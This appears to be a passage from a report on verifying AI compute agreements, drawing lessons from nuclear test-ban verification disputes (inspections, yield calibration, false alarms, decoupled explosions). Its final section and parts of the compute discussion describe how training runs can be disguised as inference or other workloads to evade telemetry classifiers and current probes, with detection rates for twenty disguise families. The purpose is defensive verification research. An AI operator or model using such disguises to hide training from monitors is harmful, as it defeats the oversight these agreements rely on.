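In the December round, the Soviets believed they were accepting an American offer. Khrushchev understood that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter. In January 1963 the two governments also disagreed over whether there should be seven or three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil.

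The two sides disagreed over whether a treaty should provide for three inspections a year or seven. By August 1962, better earthquake records had lowered the American estimate of unidentified events in the Soviet Union to 10 to 15 a year at magnitude 4.75 and above. Three inspections would have covered 20 to 30% of them, about the share that Washington had considered sufficient in 1960. Seven would have covered roughly half or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the American side, which had by then dropped the magnitude threshold and so had to worry about smaller events too.

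Suppose a year had 12 unidentified events, and inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. If one of the 12 was a secret test, three inspections would have found it 25% of the time and seven inspections 58%. If three of the 12 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would have been 62% with three inspections and 95% with seven. Three inspections would therefore have been a weak check on a single explosion but a fairly good one on a testing programme, which needs many tests.

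Khrushchev objected to inspections because he regarded inspectors as spies, and statistics had little to do with it. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, and wrote that he did not fully understand the difficulty. Burr and Montford show that the suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower's administration had seen inspections as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. They also quote Khrushchev's memoirs, in which he said that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

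Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. But when the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused any. The negotiators turned to a treaty that left out underground tests and contained no verification system, and signed it on 5 August.

Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even with a quota the Soviets could accept. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the limited treaty only on conditions including an extensive programme of underground tests.

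### Measuring the 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

The next dispute was over whether some Soviet underground nuclear tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Nobody doubted that the tests were taking place, and the treaty allowed them up to that limit.

The limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow in 1974. The Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150, and the Americans raised their proposal. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), seismographs outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits.

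To estimate an explosion's yield, analysts average its magnitude over many stations and convert the result with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P wave, whereas the rock beneath the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk does not. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales cite these published formulas for the two sites, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

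Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

American officials knew they needed a correction. In 1965 the Nevada formula had put Longshot, the 80-kiloton test in the Aleutian Islands, at 300 kilotons. They disagreed about how large the correction for Soviet tests should be, and its size determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, say that research in the 1970s had pointed to the difference between the sites, but changing the government's procedures took more than ten years of wrangling. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely"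 violations.

Even with the best correction, the estimates for a few Soviet tests were above 150 kilotons. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield at Semipalatinsk by about 36%, so a test at exactly 150 kilotons could appear as 204. A country that often tested close to the limit would therefore produce some estimates above it without breaking the rule. Van der Vink and Paine report that all the Soviet tests fell within the range of error, at 90% confidence, for explosions of 150 kilotons or less. The treaty also excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

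The treaty addressed the calibration problem by requiring each side to give the other the yields of two tests in every geologically distinct testing area. But this exchange was due only on ratification, which American administrations did not seek for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that the Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification. So doubts about yields held up the exchange of data that would have reduced them. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

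That summer they went further with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Each team placed a cable in the ground close to the device and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which gives the yield without any seismic formula. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the magnitude recorded far away. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had added new verification rules. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later.

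Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to protect American testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and both writers clearly favoured a ban, so their account of their opponents' motives deserves some caution. But their technical case is strong, because the published formulas and the 1965 test support it.

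A verifier who fitted a classifier to its own AI chips could make the same mistake, which is one more reason to run positive controls on the operator's chips when an agreement begins. If the parties waited until a dispute, each would already want a particular result.

### An earthquake in the Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismographs recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty eleven months earlier. American satellites had just observed what looked like test preparations at the site. On 20 August US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright formally told the Russian government that it had probably set off an underground nuclear explosion. The Washington Times published the suspicion on 28 August, and Russia's atomic energy minister answered the next day that the event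 was an "ordinary" earthquake, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Scare Over Seismic Event in Russia* (1997) reported.

The minister was right. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains how the accusation came about. Russia and the United States both carry out subcritical experiments, which squeeze nuclear material with ordinary explosives without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these, but from space the preparations look almost the same as those for a nuclear test.

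The seismic evidence then seemed to confirm the satellite images. Analysts estimate an event's distance from a station using the delay between the P waves and the slower S waves. At the Finnish station the Americans relied on, the delay matched that of a 1990 Soviet test, because the earthquake and the test site happened to be almost the same distance away. The delay at one station doesn't show direction, and the Americans had left out readings that would have distinguished the two locations.

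Others were already using those readings. The prototype international data centre near Washington automatically located the event about an hour after it happened, and its later estimates also placed the event in the Kara Sea. Richards and Kim put the water depth there at around 400 metres, where a nuclear test is hardly credible. Ringdal (1997) reports that Norwegian seismologists quickly placed the event at least 100 kilometres from the test site. A second Finnish station recorded a delay about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test, and P waves that were weak compared with the S waves, as in an earthquake. An aftershock followed four hours later.

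American officials took much longer to change their view. At the end of August, government spokesmen said the event had "explosive characteristics". In late September, others still described it as unresolved, although an Air Force study had by then concluded that it was most likely a small earthquake (Nilsen, 1997). The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present the seismic evidence at a research meeting.

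The CIA announced on 4 November that the event was not nuclear, but that its experts were not certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) contrasts this uncertainty with the strong consensus among seismologists in four countries that the event was an earthquake.

The images and the earthquake were both real but unrelated. Together they misled analysts, because two signals usually justify more confidence than one. Van der Vink, Park and colleagues expect more such coincidences as monitoring improves, because a more sensitive network records more small earthquakes near test sites. On the day of the second American subcritical test, seismographs recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada site. A compute verifier that learned of a large chip purchase in the same week as an unexplained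 alarm would likewise be tempted to connect the two.

The accusation also persisted after the evidence for it had weakened. Congressional Research Service (2001) still noted that "some suspect" a Russian test in August 1997, and added a second suspicion about September 1999. The second suspicion mattered more politically. The CIA could not tell from the data what two events at Novaya Zemlya that month were, and concluded that it could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough. The Federation of American Scientists reports that congressional staff heard this assessment before the Republican leader, Trent Lott, scheduled the Senate's vote on the 1996 treaty.

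The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Concerns about verification were only part of the reason. Senators also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative mentions partisan considerations.

Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, later concluded that the 1999 events, if they were explosions at all, had yields of 0.001 to 0.02 kilotons. He thought a test needed at least 5 to 10 kilotons to be militarily significant, at least 250 times as much, according to innovations-report's *Great Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations of Nuclear Test Ban*. The treaty's opponents were therefore right that monitoring had limits, but it did not follow that anyone could gain much by testing below them.

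### Who judges under the 1996 treaty

The arrangements governing the 1997 dispute deliberately separate measurement from judgment. The treaty's organization supplies data and analysis but has no authority to declare that an event was a nuclear explosion. Each state decides that for itself and may also use information from its own satellites, spies and seismographs.

A state that suspects a test may request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve. The inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, so analysts have to locate an event accurately for a visit to be useful. This vote replaces both the automatic inspections that the West wanted in 1958 and the veto that the Soviets wanted. But the inspection rules apply only once the treaty is in force, and some of the states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China,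 have not done so. Inspectors therefore cannot visit a site to settle a dispute such as the American allegation of a secret Chinese test.

This division lets the organization's staff publish a location within hours without accusing anybody, and so keep the trust of states that disagree about what happened. But it also leaves the state with the strongest suspicions to judge its own case, as the United States did in 1997.

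The error was corrected because many people could check it. Richards and Kim count more than 10,000 seismographic stations around the world, most of them outside any treaty network. An earthquake's waves reach all of them, so seismologists in Norway or at Columbia could test the American claim without permission. No outsider can record the supply current of a chip in a closed data centre, so if a verifier wrongly accused an operator, the two of them might hold the only evidence. A compute agreement should therefore give both sides identical raw recordings, which they could hand to a third party if they disagreed.

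### After a compute alarm

An alarm from the signature check should lead to an investigation, not a verdict, as Kimpson argues by analogy with nuclear safeguards. Kimpson also found that the check flagged every window of a run that never trained a model because it discarded the updates it calculated, which supports this caution. Even a correct alarm about undeclared work therefore does not prove that anyone trained a model.

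In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and accept monitoring of it. Cloud providers, laboratories and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed by both states would receive limited reports drawn from these records, compare them with chip counts and other evidence, and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy.

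Managed access is an inspection under conditions that protect the host's secrets. Arms controllers use it at chemical plants, for example, where the host may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. In a data centre, inspectors might see the logs and code for the flagged job on a machine that the operator controls, but not the other jobs in the building. This should work well when the alarm concerns one job on known chips. It would work less well if the verifier suspected that the operator had left a job out of its records, because that job could be anywhere.

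Speed is a harder problem for compute than it was for nuclear tests. A test leaves rock and radioactive gas that inspectors can still examine weeks later. An operator could finish a training run and copy the model before a committee had met, and Daley warns that detection at that point would provide information but no warning. Based on the earlier H100 figures, 10,000 chips need a little over a day to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, less time than Washington took in 1997 to send its protest. An agreement with a limit that low would need to require the operator's first answer within hours. For a run of 10^26 operations on the same chips, which takes about four months, a two-week review would still be useful.

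Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, and on graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. This leaves open who decides when the evidence is ambiguous. A secretariat that two rivals govern equally could deadlock on every serious case, much as the veto would have allowed in 1958. A quota of visits would avoid some of these disputes, because the verifier could make a visit without proving its suspicion. A small panel from other countries could break ties over interpretation, though both governments would have to trust it with some of their secrets.

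*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is fairly optimistic about such gaps. It argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements managed. It recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. The test-ban record supports the point about preparation. The calibration data for the 150-kiloton limit was easy to exchange once both governments wanted to, but neither had to hand it over before ratification.

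### How better monitoring can raise the demands

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of verification, along with the difficulty of proving that something did not happen. Daley argues that in AI these problems interact, so that solving one may worsen another.

To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a verifier may ask how many chips a state has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers also reveal how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The verifier may store the data until better analysis, including by AI, can extract more secrets from it. The inspected state therefore shares less, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents then use the uncertainty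 to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying again.

Daley bases the final step of the argument on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, and concludes that technical capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate verification. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) had made a similar point, that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without judging how much risk is acceptable.

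Sykes's review of 72 questionable events since 1960 fits the argument well. In the early 1970s seismologists argued about events of magnitude 4.3 to 5.6, and thirty years later most of the attention went to events of magnitude 2.0 to 3.5. Better instruments had resolved the old doubts, and governments moved on to doubts about smaller events. The bargaining of 1962 fits in part, because the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded, but that number rose as a share of the unidentified events.

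New measurements have also made agreement easier. Better earthquake counts helped bring the American demand down from 20 to seven, and the data exchange and joint experiments of 1988 came before a unanimous vote in the Senate. Daley's cycle therefore looks like a real risk but not an inevitable one.

The strength of Daley's argument probably depends on what the measurement exposes. A seismograph in Norway reveals little about Russia except that the ground moved, so improving it exposes few Russian secrets, but a current probe on a chip may reveal parts of the model itself. The argument is therefore stronger for instruments inside the data hall than for a power meter at the edge of the site. A verifier might do better to accept a less sensitive meter than to start a dispute over a more revealing one.

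Daley's main remedy is filterability, meaning the parties can separate the evidence of compliance from the rest of the data, and the inspected side can check what the verifier collected and kept. Daley admits nobody knows whether this can work against a state. The other remedy is to test claims of evasion before anyone uses them for political attacks. Investigators would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose their funding and repeat each other's tests. A jointly trusted panel would keep the sensitive methods secret and publish the conclusions with their margins of error. David Hafemeister, drawing on the ratification of three arms control treaties, including the one that set the 150-kiloton limit, likewise found that presenting technical issues early made them much less political at the end.

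An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out the methods that the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of joint testing, which might begin unofficially. The 1988 experiments are an encouraging precedent because the two governments measured each other's explosions two years before the Senate approved the treaty those measurements were meant to support.

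## Muffled explosions and the decoupling debate

Daley wants investigators to test claims of evasion before anyone uses them for political attacks. Governments argued for decades over one such claim about nuclear explosions and hardly tested it. In 1959 American physicists pointed out that a country could weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. In February 2026 the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test.

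### What a cavity does to the signal

In an ordinary underground test, rock closely surrounds the device. The explosion melts and crushes the nearest rock, and this sudden push sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside. The gas pushes on the walls much more gently, and if the pressure is low enough, the rock gives slightly and springs back.

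The decoupling factor D measures the effect. A muffled explosion of yield Y sends out roughly the same waves as an ordinary explosion of yield

Y / D

A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.8 units.

An explosion in a cavity still pushes the rock outward, so its signal resembles that of a smaller explosion, not an earthquake. Decoupling helps a cheater only if the weakened signal is too small for seismologists to detect or identify. It also works less well at high frequencies. In calculations that the National Research Council reproduced in 2012, the factor by which decoupling weakens the signal of a 10-kiloton explosion falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten cycles a second. Regional stations record those high frequencies, so they have made decoupling less useful.

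Albert Latter, an American physicist, presented the idea at the Geneva test-ban talks on 2 December 1959. The delegates were already arguing over how many earthquakes their network would fail to identify, and his idea meant that even a weak seismic event might be a large test. Two months later, the United States proposed a threshold of magnitude 4.75, which corresponds to about 2 kilotons under the Council's formula for hard rock. If a cavity could reduce any signal by a factor of 70, a 140-kiloton test would fit under the same threshold.

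### The few measured explosions

The first nuclear test of decoupling took place in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 the United States set off Salmon, an ordinary 5.3-kiloton explosion that left a cavity in the salt. In 1966 it set off Sterling, a 380-ton explosion, inside that cavity. Sterling's seismic signal was about 72 times weaker than an ordinary explosion of the same yield would have produced, so it looked like an explosion of about 5 tons. A calculation made just before the test had given a factor of 125.

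The Soviet Union ran a larger decoupling test at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. A 64-kiloton explosion there in 1971 had registered magnitude 6.06 and left a large cavity in the salt. In 1976 Soviet engineers set off 8 to 10 kilotons inside that cavity, and the magnitude was 4.06. A drop of two units means a signal 100 times weaker, which is what an ordinary 0.64-kiloton explosion would have produced at that site. The cavity therefore reduced the signal by a factor of 12.5 to 15.6 (8 and 10 divided by 0.64), close to the 12 to 15 that the Council reports.

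| Explosion | Year | Yield | Surroundings | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling (United States) | 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | salt | about 72 |
| Azgir (Soviet Union) | 1976 | 8 to 10 kilotons | salt | 12 to 15 |
| Mill Yard (United States) | 1985 | small | soft rock | uncertain |

Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling gave a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, roughly four times what stations recorded. The Council concluded that the factor drops steeply once an explosion is too large for its cavity. A sceptic can fairly reply that the Azgir cavity was too small and that a bigger one might have worked. Nobody has tried this, so Sterling is still the largest nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully muffled.

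Sources also disagree about whether the 1976 explosion at Azgir stayed hidden. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that the cavity concealed it from seismologists outside the Soviet Union. The Council reports that stations in Europe and Asia, and as far away as Canada, recorded it well, and that news reports promptly described it as a decoupled test. The Council's account is more convincing because it rests on a magnitude and a decoupling factor that Sykes calculated from stations up to 2,760 kilometres away, whereas Kitov offers no measurements for the claim.

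### Could a state hide a large test?

The sceptics' case has a logical part and a numerical part, and they are not equally strong. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, states the logical part: "a verifiable CTBT [comprehensive test ban treaty] is a contradiction in terms", because no technology can offer absolute assurance that nobody has carried out a very small explosion. This is true, and no seismologist disputes it. But it would count equally against almost any arms agreement, and it does not depend on muffling explosions in cavities. Most of the 26 Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk that Western seismologists missed had yields below one kiloton, and there is no sign that anyone muffled them.

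The Council quotes an assertion that a 70-kiloton test could be made to look like a 1-kiloton one and escape the monitoring network. It calls this "doubly false", because nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton test and because the network would confidently detect a 1-kiloton signal. Even experts who take decoupling seriously generally agree that it is impractical above 10 kilotons. The real dispute is therefore about tests between a few hundred tons and a few kilotons, a much narrower range than the 70-kiloton claim suggests.

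Within that range, the Council's reply relies heavily on geology. Salt holds a cavity open better than most rock, but the explosion used to make a cavity must be 14 to 20 times as large as the test the cavity could fully muffle. Seismologists know where all such explosions above 2 kilotons took place. Sykes counts eight Soviet cavities in salt that could fully muffle a test of 1 kiloton or more, with a maximum of 4.2 kilotons. All eight are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. Salt regions also tend to have few earthquakes, so even a small event there would stand out.

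A state could dig a new cavity instead, but excavation produces waste and takes equipment that satellites may photograph. A muffled test may also be more likely to leak than an ordinary one. The heat of an ordinary explosion melts the surrounding rock, whereas a muffled one leaves any cracks open to radioactive gases such as xenon. After Mill Yard, clearing the air from the tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactive material. Because this release was deliberate, it is limited evidence that muffled tests leak, but it does show that they leave radioactive gas behind.

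In hard rock, the only evidence comes from chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons, which gave decoupling factors of 20 to 40. The Council thought a cautious cheater would count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and would not attempt more than 500 tons. It concluded overall that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with factors of 50 to 100 were "not credible" for the countries that worried the United States.

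That verdict seems reasonable but less solid than the word "credible" implies, because it rests on a chain of obstacles and the Council had almost no examples of a state trying to overcome them. A state could also overcome them more easily once than many times, so the argument is strongest against a series of tests. The Council's ceiling of 500 tons in hard rock leaves room for tests that have some military use. According to its report, yields below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices, and yields from 100 tons to a kiloton could improve implosion designs. Sykes, as noted earlier, set the bar for military significance much higher.

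An argument over two Soviet tests in mines shows how hard it is to learn from past concealment. Turnbull, who thought large decoupled tests feasible, cited explosions in 1972 and 1979 as Soviet evasion. The Council answered that stations had detected both. The first, a 2.1-kiloton explosion on the Kola Peninsula, registered magnitude 4.6 at 47 stations and clearly wasn't muffled. The second supports the Council's answer less well. A Norwegian array recorded the 0.3-kiloton explosion in Ukraine, but the analysis that the Council cites appeared in 1993, a year after The New York Times had revealed the test, so it doesn't show that anyone recognised the signal in 1979.

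### Other ways to hide a test

The most discussed alternative to a cavity is a mine, where a state might set off a nuclear device during a large routine blast. Mine blasts provide poorer cover than they seem to, because a nuclear device releases its energy all at once and stands out among the small charges that miners fire in sequence. A 1993 study by Smith concluded that a hidden explosion could be at most 10% as large as the blast around it. The Council applies this limit to the largest routine mine blasts and calculates a maximum hidden explosion of 20 to 60 tons, although its summary of the same work says a few hundred tons or less.

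Mines that blast often are among the best-calibrated sites for seismic monitoring, because seismologists have hundreds of recordings from them to compare with each new signal. The blasts that seem to help a cheater hide a test also give monitors reference recordings, much as an operator's permitted work does for a signature check on AI chips.

The Council dismisses several other proposals more quickly.

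| Proposal | Why the Council doubted it |
|---|---|
| Hide the signal in that of a large earthquake | seismologists can separate the two, and nobody can predict the earthquake |
| Set off several explosions to imitate an earthquake | aimed at an old method that compared only two wave periods |
| Absorb the energy with material in the cavity | very small American trials failed |
| Test in rock that an earlier explosion had broken up | the sites are known, and broken rock leaks gas |

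The second proposal was about forty years old when the Council reviewed it, and by then seismologists recorded a broad range of wave periods. A disguise that defeats one discriminant can thus fail when monitors add another. Some evidence supports the last proposal, as explosions near the sites of earlier tests in Kazakhstan reportedly produced signals about a tenth as strong as expected. The Council considered this reduction too small to be a serious problem but recommended studying it.

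### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and used decoupling to hide them. DiNanno dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 treaty. In 2019 the State Department had only expressed concern.

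The same day, the treaty's monitoring body, the CTBTO (2026), replied that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited that statement in rejecting the accusation. A ministry spokesman called the claim "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would do so "on an equal basis" with other countries.

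On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). He would not give a yield or say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic record.

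The CTBTO then said in a second statement that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below 500 tons, the level at which it says its network can identify a nuclear explosion, so the data alone could not establish their cause. This doesn't contradict the first statement, but it weakens Li's use of it, because the absence of signs of a nuclear test doesn't rule one out when the signal is too small to show them.

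### What is established and what is alleged

No one disputes the seismic signal, which American officials, the CTBTO and the Norwegian institute NORSAR all report at 9:18 UTC from the region of Lop Nor. That an explosion caused it is an inference, and the United States has published no separate evidence for its allegation that the explosion was nuclear. As of 17 February, no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

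The best public evidence for an explosion is NORSAR's finding of a high ratio of P to S waves, which an explosion would produce. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when there is only one good recording, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The seismic discriminants that worked for North Korea's first test, a much larger event, used recordings from several stations.

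The location counts somewhat against the American account. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates place the two events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the old test site and about 60 kilometres from each other. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two jolts in quick succession, but only in the same place. However, such faint signals are hard to locate, so the true distances could be much smaller. NORSAR also cautioned that it could not locate the epicentre precisely.

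Satellite images have not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the northern tunnels from March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. They also suggest that the area suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. That is doubtful, because the Council found no salt deposits of significant thickness at the test site, and China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

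Kitov looked for events that routine processing had missed by searching the network's recordings for signals that resemble earlier events in the same area. This method can detect signals about ten times weaker than the usual methods can. It found 30 small events between 21 and 23 June in an area of nearly 600,000 square kilometres, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed the list, and Kitov did not single out any event as a test. Twenty of the events fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which Kitov takes as a sign of mining and other industry. Kitov does not give the time zone. If the hours are UTC, they would run from early afternoon to late evening in China, which would make mining a weaker explanation.

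Still, the list helps in judging whether a match could be a coincidence. If the region produces about ten such events a day, almost any date would have one, so the seismic record adds much to a secret tip about 22 June only if the tip also specified the hour or the place. The American government hasn't said whether it did.

### How large could it have been?

The Council's formulas give a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 where seismic waves travel well, and about 50 tons where they don't. This agrees with the "tens of tons" that Ben Dando of NORSAR gave Brumfiel. The table multiplies these yields by the decoupling factors.

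| Assumed factor | Where the factor comes from | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no muffling | 20 to 50 tons |
| 10 to 20 | what a cautious cheater might count on in hard rock | 200 tons to 1 kiloton |
| 40 | highest for small chemical explosions in hard rock | 800 tons to 2 kilotons |
| 70 | Sterling, in salt | 1.4 to 3.5 kilotons |

The same seismic signal could thus come from explosions whose yields differ by a factor of 175, or from a small earthquake. The last row looks least relevant, since the rock at Lop Nor is unlike Sterling's salt. The estimate in the first row could be too high, because magnitudes taken from a single station tend to be too large. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thinks that a few tons of chemical explosive could have caused the signal.

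Better evidence may exist. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, points out that China's earthquake agency runs a large seismic network, mostly closed to outsiders, whose recordings could settle the matter. The United States may also hold intercepted messages or air samples. Yeaw admitted that some countries might not trust American assessments and said that "more will be coming", according to VCDNP (2026), the bulletin of a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Inspectors could search for an underground cavity years later, but only once the treaty enters into force.

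The public evidence is consistent with a muffled test, a small earthquake or an industrial explosion. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment takes the accusation seriously, partly because of years of construction at Lop Nor. That construction is a reasonable ground for further inquiry, but it is not evidence of what happened at 9:18 that day.

### An experiment in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at its old nuclear test site in Nevada. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the experiment was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the kind of test Washington had accused China of carrying out. Scientists also released radioactive tracers to study how gas from a hidden test might spread, and will use the data to check their models and refine detection algorithms.

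The explosion belongs to a series that includes seven experiments, none with nuclear explosive material, and compares ordinary, partly muffled and fully muffled explosions in the same tunnel complex. NNSA (2023), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, announced the first explosion in October 2023, and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives its size as 16.3 metric tons. The debate lacked this kind of controlled comparison for most of its history. The series will not settle the debate completely, because a chemical explosive releases its energy less densely than a nuclear one, and the Council considered this a source of uncertainty in hard rock.

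Tests like these can themselves arouse suspicion, since a chemical explosion at an old nuclear site also shakes the ground. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) examines how a neutrino detector placed near the explosion could set an upper limit on any fission. Nuclear fission releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered and that a cavity cannot muffle. The method requires the tester's cooperation, so it could help an honest state clear itself but would not catch a state testing in secret.

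### What to ask about a disguise

The possibility of decoupling changed how people interpreted the magnitude 2.75 event of 22 June 2020, though it added no evidence about the event itself. The magnitude would otherwise have suggested a tiny explosion at most, but a decoupled test of hundreds of tons could have produced the same signal.

Small earthquakes and mine blasts far outnumber any hidden tests, just as permitted workloads can outnumber secret training runs in a fleet of chips. If every muffled test left a record like Makanchi's, and one in ten small natural or industrial events did too, then ten small events a day would produce about 365 false alarms a year. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, but the real rate has to be measured before anyone can say how strongly such a record suggests a test.

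The same applies to AI chips. If operators can disguise training as inference, a verifier may start to treat ordinary inference readings as possible training, and then no reading could clear an honest operator. Some disguise nearly always exists, so it is more useful to ask how much it costs, how large a run it could hide and what other traces it leaves.

A disguise that slows training is harder to accept for larger runs. If it made training ten times slower, then under the earlier assumptions 10,000 H100s would need about 12 days instead of 28 hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, which a determined operator might accept. A run of 10^26 would take more than three years instead of four months. The operator could keep to the original schedule with 100,000 chips, but buying, housing and powering ten times as many chips would each leave traces that the disguise would not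 hide.

The decoupling factor measured at Sterling did not carry over to Azgir, and a disguise that works on one chip may likewise fail across thousands. But the Council also relied on the cheater's own uncertainty, which protects a compute agreement less because an operator can rehearse on its own chips in private, while a state rehearsing a muffled nuclear test risked detection each time. Verifiers can also practice, far more cheaply than in Nevada, by running disguised training on a test cluster before an agreement depends on catching it.

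## Training disguised as other work in published tests

In small-scale tests, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training jobs on their own chips and measured how often their telemetry classifier detected them. Gargiulo and Kulp did the same with their current probe. Because each team designed both the disguises and the detector, the results show how well a monitor detects disguises its own designers thought of. An operator with years of experience and a national budget would probably be harder to catch.

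### Twenty families in five rounds

Rahman and Tajdari ran their test in five rounds. In each round, they designed new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then refitted the classifier with examples of those disguises. They ended with 20 families of disguise, some with several variants.

The table groups the disguise families by type. The third column gives detection rates for a baseline classifier fitted only to undisguised work. The last column gives the rates when the classifier had examples of other disguises but none from the family being tested, which is closest to the situation of a verifier facing a new kind of disguise.

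| Type of disguise | Families | Caught by the baseline classifier | Caught with examples of other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip is | 6 | 0 to 96% | 59 to 100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other workloads | 2 | 18 to 36% | 99 to 100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 3 | 52 to 100% | 87 to 100% |
| Combinations of these | 2 | 19 to 100% | 98 to 100% |
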